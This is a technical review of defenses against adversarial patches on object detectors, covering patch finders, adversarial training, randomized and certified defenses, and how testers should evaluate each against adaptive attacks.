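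*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents Ad-YOLO, an object detector that reports patches itself. Ji, Feng and colleagues added a "patch" class to the last layer of YOLOv2 and trained the network on photographs carrying 160 different patches. Ad-YOLO is supposed to draw one box around the person and another around the patch, but the original version doesn't remove the patch. Zheng and colleagues turned its patch boxes into masks to compare it with the other defenses.

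In the Ad-YOLO paper's own tests, the detector found people almost as well with new patches as with those used in training, but the same attack method had produced all 200 patches. On photographs kept out of training, average precision for people was 78.70% with patches from the training set and 77.82% with the 40 new ones.

In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate detector whose only class is "patch", aimed at patches that look like ordinary pictures. During training, the network processes each image twice, once unchanged and once with the details sharpened everywhere. A penalty on the difference between the internal features of the two versions pushes the network to recognize the patch even when its surroundings are just as detailed. In use, NAPGuard first blurs areas where the broad, low-frequency part of the image is strong, which is meant to make fine adversarial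 detail stand out. Both steps assume that the harmful part of a patch lies mainly in fine detail.

NAPGuard can mark patches only with rectangular boxes. Zheng and colleagues found that it performs worse on irregularly shaped patches, which they attribute to those boxes and to training only on rectangular patches.

### Content that does not belong in the scene

Three newer defenses compare the patch with its surroundings or with images in general. PAD, by Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), relies on two cues. The content of a patch has little to do with its surroundings, as when a square of coloured blotches sits on a coat, and the patch differs in image quality from the rest of the picture because the attacker produced it separately. PAD needs no training on patches. It gets outlines from the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose network that divides a picture into objects and regions.

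The image-quality cue should be weaker in the field than in digital tests, because a printed patch passes through the same lens, sensor and compression as the coat behind it, unlike a digitally pasted one. PAD is also too slow for live video. Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per image.

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents NutNet, which uses an autoencoder trained to rebuild small pieces of clean images well and anything else badly. NutNet splits an image into pieces and rebuilds them. Where the copy differs strongly from the original, it treats the area as a patch and paints it grey. Lin and colleagues designed NutNet for appearing attacks as well as hiding attacks, since most earlier defenses dealt only with hiding.

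DIFFender uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures from text. According to Zheng and colleagues, it uses one tuned text prompt to locate the patch and another to repaint the area as it might have looked without the patch. Because the published code was incomplete, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt part of the defense from its description, so their results may not match the original's.

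### What each defense assumes

The table lists the assumption behind each defense and the kind of pattern that would violate it. Such a pattern may not also fool the object detector, so an adaptive attack tests whether one pattern can do both. The last column gives the drop in AP50 for people, from 92.70%, on images without a patch, averaged over the 11 detectors in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

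| Defense | Assumption about patches | What would violate it | AP50 points lost on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Sharper edges than the scene | Soft colour transitions, or a scene full of fine texture | 6.06 |
| Jedi | More varied pixel values than natural images | A few flat colours, or a very busy background | 4.84 |
| Z-Mask | Internal features far outside their usual range | An effect spread over many features, each within its normal range | 1.71 |
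| SAC | Similar enough to training patches for the segmenter to find most of each one; known shape and size | An unfamiliar style, or several thin or scattered pieces | 0.00 |
| Ad-YOLO | Similar to the 160 training patches | Patches from a different attack method | 0.01 |
| NAPGuard | Harmful content in fine detail; roughly rectangular outline | An effect carried by broad shapes, or an irregular outline | 0.02 |
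| PAD | Content and image quality that don't match the surroundings | A motif that suits a garment or vehicle, printed and photographed with it | 1.29 |
| NutNet | Hard to rebuild for a network trained on clean images | A pattern that the autoencoder rebuilds accurately | 3.29 |
| DIFFender | Separable from the scene by a diffusion model and a text prompt | A picture the model accepts as part of the scene | 6.15 |

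The three networks trained on patches did almost no harm to clean images, but their assumptions are the hardest to check, because nobody can list everything such a network will fail to recognize. The assumptions behind LGS and Jedi are easy to state and check. A tester can compute gradients and entropy on footage from the site before running any attack, and if ordinary hedges and fences exceed the thresholds, the defense will damage clean images there.

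### Why natural-looking patches get through

An attacker can make a patch that looks like a picture of a dog. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) presents GNAP, an attack that uses a generative network to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. GNAP adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate patch looks like the network's usual output. DM-NAP does much the same with a diffusion model.

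Zheng and colleagues compared these two attacks with ordinary noisy patches. The table shows how many points of AP50 each of six defenses restored, with the AP50 without a defense in brackets.

| Defense | AdvPatch (33.89) | GNAP (73.48) | DM-NAP (71.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | +18.48 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| Ad-YOLO | +23.45 | +2.00 | +0.93 |
| NAPGuard | +40.47 | +7.78 | +2.78 |
| PAD | +34.47 | +9.67 | +13.36 |
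| NutNet | +38.43 | +7.02 | +10.09 |
| DIFFender | +17.70 | −5.97 | +0.85 |

All six defenses gained far less against GNAP's dog pictures, partly because these are weak attacks. If the clean average of 92.70% is taken as a rough ceiling, AdvPatch lowered the detectors' average by about 59 points and GNAP by only about 19. PAD restored 59% of the loss under AdvPatch and 50% under GNAP, so its gain against GNAP was small mostly because there was little to restore. NutNet's share fell from 65% to 37%, which suggests a real weakness against GNAP.

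SAC restored nothing under GNAP because it failed to find the patch. Its masks overlapped the true patch area by 0.07%, compared with 20.92% for AdvPatch. A small gain in AP50 can mean either that the defense missed the patch or that the patch did little damage, so testers should also report the undefended score.

Researchers disagree about why patch finders miss natural-looking patches. Wu and colleagues argue that the fine detail in these patches resembles that of their surroundings, whereas noisy patches stand out. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of both kinds and found little difference at high frequencies. They instead attribute the misses to differences between the natural-looking patches and those the defenses were trained on.

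Their evidence comes from Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares sets of images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. By this measure, the noisy patches were similar to one another and the natural-looking ones were further away. A patch that AdvTexture produced against YOLOv2 was also far from the other patches, although it doesn't look natural, and it got past both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. This suggests that the defenses miss patches because they are unfamiliar, not because they look natural, although it is only one patch.

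This explanation fits defenses trained on patches better than others. NutNet was not trained on patches, so its problem is more likely that a realistic dog is close to the clean images its autoencoder can rebuild.

Published results conflict for defenses based on pixel statistics. Tarchoun and colleagues conclude that even natural-looking patches need high entropy, but in their tests on INRIA photographs, Jedi located only 38.80% of these patches, while LGS located 73.11%. Wu and colleagues measured an AP50 of just 4.09% for LGS as a detector of GNAP patches. The two groups used different scoring rules and different sets of patches, so a buyer can't rely on either figure for LGS.

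### Retraining on more kinds of patch

Training on a wider variety of patches should help if unfamiliar patches are the problem. Zheng and colleagues built a dataset of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, where a type is one attack method run against one detector. Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on it raised AP50 by an average of 15.09 points over seven attack methods.

That average combines results on attack methods seen and unseen in training. The training set included patches from five of the seven methods, and the average gain on those was 9.63 points. It excluded the other two, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, along with an appearing attack, so the retrained defenses learned from 90 of the 94 types. The average gain on AdvCloak and AdvTshirt was 28.73 points, but the results varied widely.

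| Defense | AdvCloak, before → after | AdvTshirt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 → 71.29 | 34.27 → 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29 → 22.36 | 8.19 → 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 → 73.16 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

The defenses gained more on unseen methods mainly because they started from much lower scores. SAC went from nearly useless to fairly good on AdvCloak, while Ad-YOLO hardly improved and still missed most people.

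The choice of retraining data also mattered. When the researchers retrained SAC on Wu and colleagues' older dataset, which has 25 patches, it reached 63.19% on AdvCloak, which is most of the improvement from a much smaller variety of patches. Retraining NAPGuard on Apricot, a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches, made it worse on both unseen methods. More data doesn't always help, so a vendor who updates a patch finder should rerun the old tests as well as the new ones.

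These results support the idea that unfamiliarity is a large part of the problem, but they don't show how well the retrained defenses would handle an adaptive attacker. The researchers optimized the AdvCloak and AdvTshirt patches against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 without a patch finder in front, so the tests on these two unseen methods were not adaptive either.

*We Can Always Catch You* (2021) proposes a way to keep such a defense up to date. A fast check looks for known patch signatures, and a slower one analyses the meaning of the scene in a sample of images. When the slower check catches an unknown patch, the defender adds its signature to the fast one. This works much like antivirus software and has the same limit, since the defender can't add the signature of a patch that both checks miss.

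### When the mask is wrong

A buyer should look at what a defense masks before choosing how to fill the masked area. Zheng and colleagues tried black, grey and repainted fills with each defense. Black did better than grey, repainting gave mixed results, and the differences between fills were small compared with those between defenses. Repainting also has a drawback for surveillance, because the operator sees a guess in place of the masked area.

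Masking the wrong region can hide the object the detector is supposed to find. In tests with printed patches, PAD found and removed the patches but often mistook people for patches too, and several defenses that had done worse than PAD in digital tests did better than it. PAD's confusion of people with patches follows from its assumptions, since a person in front of a plain wall also differs from the surroundings.

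Masking a patch sometimes lowers a detector's accuracy further than leaving the patch in place. Under hiding attacks, YOLOv7 had an average AP50 of 65.14% with no defense, 63.66% with NutNet, and 56.53% with DIFFender. NutNet had the best average across the 11 detectors but did not help YOLOv7, so a good average does not prove that a defense will help a particular detector. On clean images, DIFFender lowered one transformer-based detector's accuracy by 16 points.

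Better masks can't solve the problem of patterns that cover a whole object. If a person wears a shirt and trousers made from an adversarial texture, a perfect mask blacks out nearly the entire person, and the detector must then recognize a black silhouette. A truck painted all over with such a pattern poses the same problem. The benchmark included AdvTexture only as patches stuck onto people, and Zheng and colleagues leave clothes and cars to future work. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks, which should help when a mask covers part of an object but may not when it covers everything.

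An attacker might also try to trigger the mask by wearing a busy pattern that has no effect on the object detector but makes the defense black out the wearer. Rossolini and colleagues considered attacks that cause extra masking when they tested Z-Mask. Acceptance tests should therefore include harmless but suspicious-looking items, such as checked shirts, printed bags and squares of random pixels, and record how often the detector misses the people wearing or carrying them.

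The tester should count how many people or vehicles the complete system detects at its operating threshold, with and without the defense, because mask accuracy is a poor substitute for that count. NAPGuard drew the most accurate masks in the benchmark, but NutNet was better at restoring detections even though its masks were only average. A mask that spills over onto the pavement does little damage, while a much tighter one may leave enough of the patch for the attack to work. Larger patches were easier to find, but detection of the people carrying them was worse.

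Liu and colleagues note that a mask can also serve as an alarm. Even if the detector still misses the person after the patch is removed, the system can alert a guard that someone may be carrying a patch. If a vendor claims this as a benefit, the tester has to count false alarms per hour on ordinary footage from the site, because guards will soon ignore an alarm that often goes off for harmless objects such as striped umbrellas.

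## Detectors trained or randomized to resist patches

Masking fails when a pattern covers the whole object. The alternative is to leave the pattern in the picture and change the detector so that it still finds the object. Developers mostly use adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacks generated against it during training. A smaller group of defenses makes random choices while the system runs, so that the attacker can't know exactly how the system will process the patch.

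### Training as a contest

Adversarial training places the attacker's optimization inside the detector's own. In the version that Li and colleagues use for patches, the developer looks for the detector weights

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\odot M\rVert_{\infty}\le\beta} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta\odot M),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a training image, y lists its true boxes, and L is the training loss, which is large when the detector f misses or misplaces objects. M marks the pixels that the attacker may change, δ is the change, and β is the largest change allowed at any pixel. The inner maximization finds the patch that raises L the most for the current detector. The outer minimization then adjusts the detector's weights to lower L, and the attacker has to search for a new patch against the improved detector.

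An older version of this training lets the attacker change every pixel in the image, but only slightly, typically by 4/255 of the brightness range. A printed object can't do this, because the attacker would have to edit the camera's output. Even so, a Faster R-CNN trained this way with the AdvOD method resisted patches better than an ordinarily trained one.

An adversarially trained detector is easier to test fairly than one with a patch finder in front. It is a single neural network, so the tester can run the basic patch-making procedure on it unchanged, and backpropagation gives the true gradient of the whole defended system. Many patch finders make yes-or-no decisions about pixels, which provide no useful gradient, so an attack may fail even though a successful patch exists. Li and colleagues attacked their trained detectors directly and needed no substitute gradients. A failed attack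 on such a detector doesn't prove that no successful patch exists, but it is better evidence of robustness than a failure caused by missing gradients.

### Stored patches instead of fresh ones

Generating new attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation, so a developer may prefer to make a few patches, train on them, and repeat. The cat-and-mouse experiment with YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* used this method for five rounds. With one new patch per round, average precision was 0.10 below the grey-patch level, averaged over all pairings of detectors and test patches. With three patches per round, the results improved, but each newly trained detector did worse against the previous round's patches than its predecessor had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set fixed this.

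The paper concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough. This conclusion applies mainly to training on a small set of precomputed patches, which only roughly approximates the inner maximum in the formula.

If too many training objects carry a patch, the detector may learn to treat the patch as part of a person and report people wherever one appears. The YOLOv10 experiment put patches on a quarter of the training objects, and its tests also placed patches at random spots in the image to expose this fault. An acceptance test can check for the same fault by hanging a patch on an empty wall.

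### How PBCAT trains a detector

PBCAT, the method of Li and colleagues, generates its attacks afresh and combines strong changes in small areas with faint changes everywhere:

1. For about half the objects in an image, the program picks a square at a random position near the centre of the object's box. A fixed position would let the detector work out the edges of the box from the patch. The side of the square is 0.28 times the box's diagonal, so in a box of 150 by 300 pixels it measures about 95 pixels and covers a fifth of the box.
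2. The program divides the square into 8 × 8 = 64 sub-patches.
3. Backpropagation shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The program averages the size of this gradient within each sub-patch and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages.
4. In those 32, it shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, by at most 64/255.
5. It adds a faint change of at most 4/255 to every pixel in the image.
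6. The detector trains on the result.

The limit in step 4 makes the training patches weaker than real ones. PBCAT shifts a pixel's colour by at most a quarter of the brightness range, while a printed patch can replace it completely.

PBCAT keeps the computation for training manageable by using a single backward pass to compute two gradients, one for the image's pixels and one for the detector's weights. Ordinary adversarial training uses several backward passes to improve the attack before each weight update. PBCAT updates the attack and the weights together, repeats this eight times on the same batch of images, and goes through the dataset correspondingly fewer times. Each repetition starts from the previous one's attack. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD. Li and colleagues attribute most of the difference to selecting the sub-patches on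 a CPU.

### What each part contributes

The table gives AP50 for people, in percent, for Faster R-CNN under attacks optimized directly against each trained detector.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
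| Random half of the sub-patches and faint changes | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone barely helped, even against AdvPatch, which is itself a patch. Training on both patches and faint changes helped a lot against AdvPatch, but did worse against both texture attacks than training on faint changes alone. The detector outperformed AdvOD against all three attacks only when the program chose sub-patches by their gradients.

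Li and colleagues report both 60.2% and 63.3% for the full method against AdvTexture. If the two figures come from separate runs, a three-point difference between methods may only reflect variation between runs.

Results against AdvTexture are also very sensitive to the settings. Keeping 30% of the sub-patches instead of half lowered AP50 to 43.7%, and keeping 70% lowered it to 19.0%. Dividing the square into 16 sub-patches gave 50.8%, while treating each pixel as its own sub-patch gave 20.4%, although the pixel version did slightly better than the standard one against AdvCaT. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they used for the main results, so the final figures may be somewhat too high. A buyer should ask for results on attacks that weren't used to choose the settings.

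Training on larger patches can make a detector less robust to adversarial clothing. In a version with 16 sub-patches, doubling the side of the square lowered AP50 from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture and from 78.3% to 63.4% against AdvPatch. Li and colleagues suspect that large, strong patches destroy so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from, which is why they cover the rest of the image with faint changes.

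### Other detectors and other attacks

PBCAT helps some detectors considerably more than others. Li and colleagues also trained FCOS, a one-stage detector, and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Each cell gives AP50 with ordinary training, then with PBCAT.

| Detector | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 53.9 → 58.0 | 0.0 → 55.1 | 0.1 → 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 → 56.3 | 0.3 → 16.8 | 2.8 → 56.8 |

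FCOS gained much more against AdvTexture than against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR gained much more against AdvCaT. AdvOD lowered FCOS's AP50 under AdvPatch from 53.9% to 29.9%. PBCAT's results on Faster R-CNN are therefore weak evidence about a vendor's product built on another detector.

Keeping the trained weights secret may not help much either. A patch optimized on one of these two PBCAT-trained detectors left the other at 59.9%, close to the results of attacking each detector directly.

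Li and colleagues didn't train a YOLO detector because their method starts from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features) already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and no such backbone was available for YOLO. Zhang and colleagues, whose spectral decomposition work puts a masking step in front of adversarially trained detectors, replaced YOLOv8's backbone and applied the AdvOD recipe. The resulting detector scored only 66.25% on clean INRIA photographs, compared with 95.96% for Faster R-CNN trained with AdvOD. This is a serious gap because many deployed systems use YOLO.

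PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 only slightly on INRIA, from 96.2% to 95.4%, and raised it from 86.4% to 92.5% on rendered people. The loss may be larger on harder images. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a small YOLO detector on patched images of people as a comparison for their randomized defense. Its mean AP50 over the 80 classes of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, fell from 56.2% to 53.9%. Accuracy may fall most on distant objects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, attribute an adversarially trained detector's weaker results at long range to its difficulty with small objects. The buyer should therefore check clean accuracy at the longest range in the specification.

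Resistance to one attack may not carry over to a larger or less restricted one. In the spectral-decomposition tests, a Faster R-CNN trained on faint changes kept an AP50 of 55.46% under AdvPatch but only 9.59% under AdvTshirt, which covers more of the body. Protection may not carry over between classes either. Wu and colleagues' detector, trained on patched stop signs, resisted patches on stop signs well, but rectangular patches on people still succeeded in 67.6% of images, compared with 68.5% for the undefended detector.

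The clothing experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a harder test. They optimized every pixel of a shirt and trousers, without AdvTexture's repeating unit or AdvCaT's camouflage colours. A Faster R-CNN trained on faint changes scored 62.65% against a pattern made for the undefended detector, but only 5.97% against a pattern made for the trained one. With printed clothes on two people, the attack's success rate rose from 5.47% to 76.56%. Nobody has published a test of PBCAT against this attack, so its 60% against AdvTexture is probably an optimistic estimate of how it would do against adversarial clothing in general.

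### Canaries and woodpeckers

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) add defensive patches to the image and leave the detector unchanged. A "canary" is a small picture of an object, such as a zebra, that the detector recognizes in a clean image but misses when an adversarial patch is nearby. A "woodpecker" is a pattern that counteracts the adversarial patch, so that the detector again detects a person the patch had hidden.

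With most patches, the detector still produces a box around the hidden person, but with a score too low to report. The method depends on these boxes. For YOLOv8, it looks for boxes that score between 0.05 and the detection threshold of 0.25, pastes a canary or woodpecker in or beside each one, and runs the detector again. It raises an alarm if the detector misses the canary or detects a new person.

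Feng and colleagues trained canaries with a loss that rewards detection in clean images and penalizes it in attacked ones. For woodpeckers, the loss rewards detecting the real people in both kinds of image. About a hundred attacked images were enough for most detectors. The combined check raised false alarms on 5.5% of clean images. At ten images per second, roughly the speed they report, that would average one false alarm every two seconds, so an operator would need a rule requiring several alarms in a row.

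The defense randomizes which canary it uses and where it places it. Feng and colleagues made adaptive patches for 488 images, each optimized both to hide the person and to keep the canary visible. When the defense always placed a giraffe canary on the left, 338 patches succeeded, but none did when it chose the canary at random from three and placed it randomly on the left or right. With a woodpecker canary, the number of successful patches fell from 228 with a fixed position to none when the position was chosen at random from two.

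Those zeros are less conclusive than they look, because Feng and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as a patch that works against every combination and don't report how often a patch would escape a single random draw. A patch that beat four of the six canary combinations would escape two-thirds of single draws, though repeated draws on video would probably catch it soon.

An attacker could also push the hidden person's score below 0.05, so that the program finds no box, pastes nothing and treats the image as clean. In a test on 40 images, this required enlarging the patch from 22% of the person's area to 105% on average. Feng and colleagues reasonably call such a patch impractical. But adversarial clothing covers most of its wearer by design, and their printed tests used only patches that people held, so the obvious next test is clothing optimized to suppress these low-scoring boxes.

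### New detectors for every frame

AdROD varies the detector itself using a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes random numbers as input and computes small changes to the weights of an ordinary detector, so different numbers give a different detector. A hypernetwork that generated all the weights of a small YOLO detector would need 635 million parameters. AdROD's needs about 10 million because it generates only compact corrections.

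AdROD also gives each generated detector its own scrambled copy of the image, shuffling the pixels within 4-by-4 blocks according to the same random numbers that generate the detector. During training, each detector learns to detect objects in images scrambled its way. Training uses only clean images and penalizes detectors for having weights that are too alike.

The defense needed both kinds of variation. On photographs of stop signs, a patch made for the undefended detector succeeded against it 72.8% of the time. Varying the weights alone lowered this to 61.3%, scrambling alone to 49.8%, and the two together to 19.5%.

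AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors on every frame and keeps the confident detections and the low-confidence ones on which the detectors disagree most, since a patch rarely fools all of them equally. It then adds the ordinary detector's results. Mean AP50 on clean COCO images fell only from 56.2% to 54.1%, but throughput on a small vehicle computer fell to 5.4 frames per second. AdROD-II runs the ordinary detector until a tracked object vanishes for three frames, then starts the generated ones. It averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack. If a patch hides an object from the moment it comes into view, the object is never tracked, so AdROD-II may never start the generated detectors.

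Road-test results varied with the set-up. In Wu and colleagues' outdoor trial with a printed patch, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I. In a vehicle-security challenge run by a third party, where a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller, a high-resolution version of the attack succeeded in 31.0%. Neither patch was optimized with AdROD switched on.

In their adaptive tests, Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers drawn while the system runs. At each step, the attacker optimized the patch against the ordinary detector and several freshly generated ones. With two generated detectors, the attack's success rate rose from 19.5% to 25.7%. With ten, it fell to 15.3%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fooling many detectors with one patch.

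Weak optimization is another possible explanation. Ten detectors should give the attacker a better estimate of the average they need to lower, yet the resulting patch did worse than a patch made without regard to the defense. A tester should try longer runs and several starting patterns before trusting the low figure. A second attack, which also tried to make the generated detectors agree with one another, did no better. These adaptive tests used digital patches on single images of stop signs, so they don't cover AdROD-II, people, vehicles or printed patches. AdROD isn't designed to stop appearing attacks.

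### Averaging over the random choices

To attack a randomized defense, the tester adds its random choices to the average that the patch has to minimize:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,z}\big[\,s\big(D_z(A(x,\delta,t))\big)\,\big]$$

Here z stands for everything the defense chooses at random, such as a canary's position or a detector's weights, and D_z is the resulting defended detector. As with lighting and angles, the tester draws new values of z at every step. The tester then runs the finished patch against many fresh draws of z and reports the average miss rate, because the result of a single run may be due to a lucky draw.

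## Certified defenses and what their guarantees cover

When an attack on a defended detector fails, a better attack might still succeed. For a given object in a given image, a certified defense can rule this out with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide the object. The proof covers every pattern an attacker could print, including those optimized with full knowledge of the defense.

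Suppose the attacker may fill one region of an image x with any pixels they like. Let R be the list of allowed regions, A_R(x) the set of all images the attacker can produce, g the object's true box, and D(x′) the boxes that the defended detector draws on an attacked image x′. The object has a certificate if

$$\forall x'\in A_R(x)\;\;\exists\, b\in D(x'):\quad \frac{|g\cap b|}{|g|}>T$$

A box counts as a detection if its intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that it covers, exceeds a threshold T. T is usually zero, so a box that covers only a corner of the object counts. Testers apply the proof to labelled photographs and report certified recall, the share of objects that receive a certificate.

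*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the right answer, from certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. The paper is about image classifiers, but the distinction also applies to object detectors. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues includes two certified defenses. ObjectSeeker guarantees a box on the object, while DetectorGuard guarantees either a box or an alert.

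### DetectorGuard

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, check an ordinary detector against a second network that a small patch can influence only locally:

1. The ordinary detector draws its boxes.
2. The second network scores small overlapping pieces of the image, each 33 by 33 pixels and 8 pixels from the next, for every class of object. It replaces negative scores with zero.
3. The program slides a window over these scores, adds them up, and marks the places where the total is high. The marks show where objects probably are, without their class.
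4. The program erases all marks inside the ordinary detector's boxes. If a large cluster of marks remains, the system raises an alert and returns no boxes. Otherwise it returns the ordinary detector's boxes.

If the ordinary detector draws a box where there are no marks, the system keeps the box. The second network can therefore miss many objects without harming results on clean images.

The proof relies on the small size of the pieces. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 pieces in each direction, so in an image of 416 by 416 pixels it can change the scores at no more than 64 of the network's 48 × 48 = 2,304 positions. The attacker wants to lower these scores but can't push them below zero, so the tester sets all 64 to zero and recomputes the marks. If a large cluster remains inside the object's true box, no pattern on a patch at that location can remove it, and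 the system must either draw a box there or raise an alert. The tester repeats this for every allowed patch location, and the object gets a certificate only if it passes at all of them.

An alert counts as a success in this proof, even though it comes without any boxes. If a system acts on boxes and nobody responds to alerts, an attacker can hide every object in the frame by triggering an alert. The certificate also doesn't cover the class, so a box labelled "bus" over a pedestrian would satisfy it.

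False alerts are another drawback. With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, Xiang and Mittal found them on 4.0% of clean images from VOC, a standard photo dataset with 20 object classes, and on 1.6% of clean COCO images. At 25 frames per second, a 4% rate would average one false alert per second.

### ObjectSeeker

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, use only an ordinary detector but run it many times on partly masked copies of the image:

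1. The program draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, one with everything on one side of the line masked and one with everything on the other side masked. This gives 120 masked copies.
3. The detector processes every masked copy and the original.
4. The program discards a box from a masked copy as a duplicate if a box of the same class from the original covers more than 60% of it.
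5. It groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, replaces each group with one box around all of them, and adds the boxes from the original.

The program doesn't need to find the patch, and it uses the same lines whatever the patch's size or shape. If a line doesn't cross the patch, the whole patch lies on one side, and one of the two copies of the image masks that side. Only a patch that spans nearly the full width and height of the image would cross every line.

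### An example with one patch

The drawing shows an image of 8 by 8 cells with three lines in each direction. T marks a truck that fills 24 cells, including the four that a patch (P) covers. In the right-hand panel, the program has masked (#) everything to the left of the middle vertical line.

```
Original image              Left half masked

. . | . . | . . | . .       # # | # # | . . | . .
. . | . . | . . | . .       # # | # # | . . | . .
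----+-----+-----+----       ----+-----+-----+----
. . | . . | . . | . .       # # | # # | . . | . .
. T | T T | T T | T .       # # | # # | T T | T .
----+-----+-----+----       ----+-----+-----+----
. T | P P | T T | T .       # # | # # | T T | T .
. T | P P | T T | T .       # # | # # | T T | T .
----+-----+-----+----       ----+-----+-----+----
. T | T T | T T | T .       # # | # # | T T | T .
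. . | . . | . . | . .       # # | # # | . . | . .
```

None of the six lines crosses the patch, so six of the 12 masked copies are free of it. The copy on the right shows the most of the truck, 12 cells. It contains no attacked pixels, so it is identical to the copy the program would make without an attack, and the detector must return the same boxes for both. A tester can therefore work out the certificate from the clean photograph.

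Suppose the detector draws a "truck" box on this copy that is four cells wide and four high. It covers 12 cells of truck and 4 of background. Two things can then happen:

- The program keeps the box, which covers 12/24 = 50% of the truck.
- The program discards the box because a "truck" box from the original image covers more than 60% of it, or more than 9.6 cells. At most 4 of those cells are background, so the other box covers more than 5.6 cells of the truck, or 23%.

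The attacker may control the boxes on the original image, but a box that misses the truck can't cause the program to discard the good one. Merging boxes only makes them larger, so it can't reduce the coverage. At least 23% of the truck therefore ends up inside a "truck" box, whatever the patch looks like. In general, if m is the box from a patch-free copy and τ is the duplicate threshold (here 0.6), the condition is

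$$\frac{\tau\,|m|-|m\setminus g|}{|g|}>T$$

where |m ∖ g| is the part of the box that lies outside the object.

This covers only one patch position. If the attacker moves the patch one cell to the right, it crosses the middle vertical line, and the best remaining copy shows only a strip of six truck cells. If the detector can't recognize a truck from any such strip, the truck gets no certificate, even though it was safe at the first position. With a line between every pair of adjacent columns, one copy would show a third of the truck, which explains why more lines raise certified recall. Xiang and colleagues found little further gain beyond 30 lines.

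### How many objects receive a certificate

The table gives certified recall, in percent, for one square patch covering 1% of the image. Xiang and colleagues ran both defenses with the same detector, YOLOR, and counted any overlap as a detection. A patch is far from an object if the gap is more than 10% of the image's height and width. KITTI contains road scenes with cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

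| Images | Defense | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |

With another detector, DetectorGuard certified 31.2% of VOC objects and 11.4% of COCO objects against a distant patch. Xiang and Mittal's own figures with YOLOv4 are lower, at 24.6% and 10.1%, but they used a smaller patch (0.6% of the image) and a different definition of "far".

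Only the last column applies to a patch that someone wears or holds. It also gives the rate when the attacker may put the patch anywhere in the image, because positions on the object are the hardest to defend. On KITTI, the dataset with images most like a road camera's, ObjectSeeker certifies about one object in ten. Low rates are partly unavoidable because a patch could completely cover any object smaller than itself, and 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch.

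An object can lack a certificate even if no attacker could hide it. The proof must rule out attacks at every patch position and with any pixel values, including ones that no printer could produce.

The certified recall of 82.3% for distant patches on KITTI is higher than the detector's ordinary recall of 80% without an attack, because ordinary recall requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while certified recall requires only some overlap. A certified recall is therefore not comparable with a vendor's ordinary recall.

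### Stricter overlap, larger patches

Requiring more overlap lowers certified recall sharply when the patch is on the object. For these patches, ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC is 18.0% at an overlap threshold of T = 0, but only 4.35% when averaged over all values of T from 0 to 1. The corresponding averages are 34.5% for far patches and 25.7% for close ones.

A box around the whole image satisfies even a high IoA requirement, because it covers 100% of every object in the image. Xiang and colleagues point out that any defense that raises alerts could therefore gain an IoA guarantee by replacing each alert with image-sized boxes of every class. An operator would learn that a person is present but not where. To rule this out, they built a version of ObjectSeeker that guarantees an IoU above 0.5. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against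 far patches.

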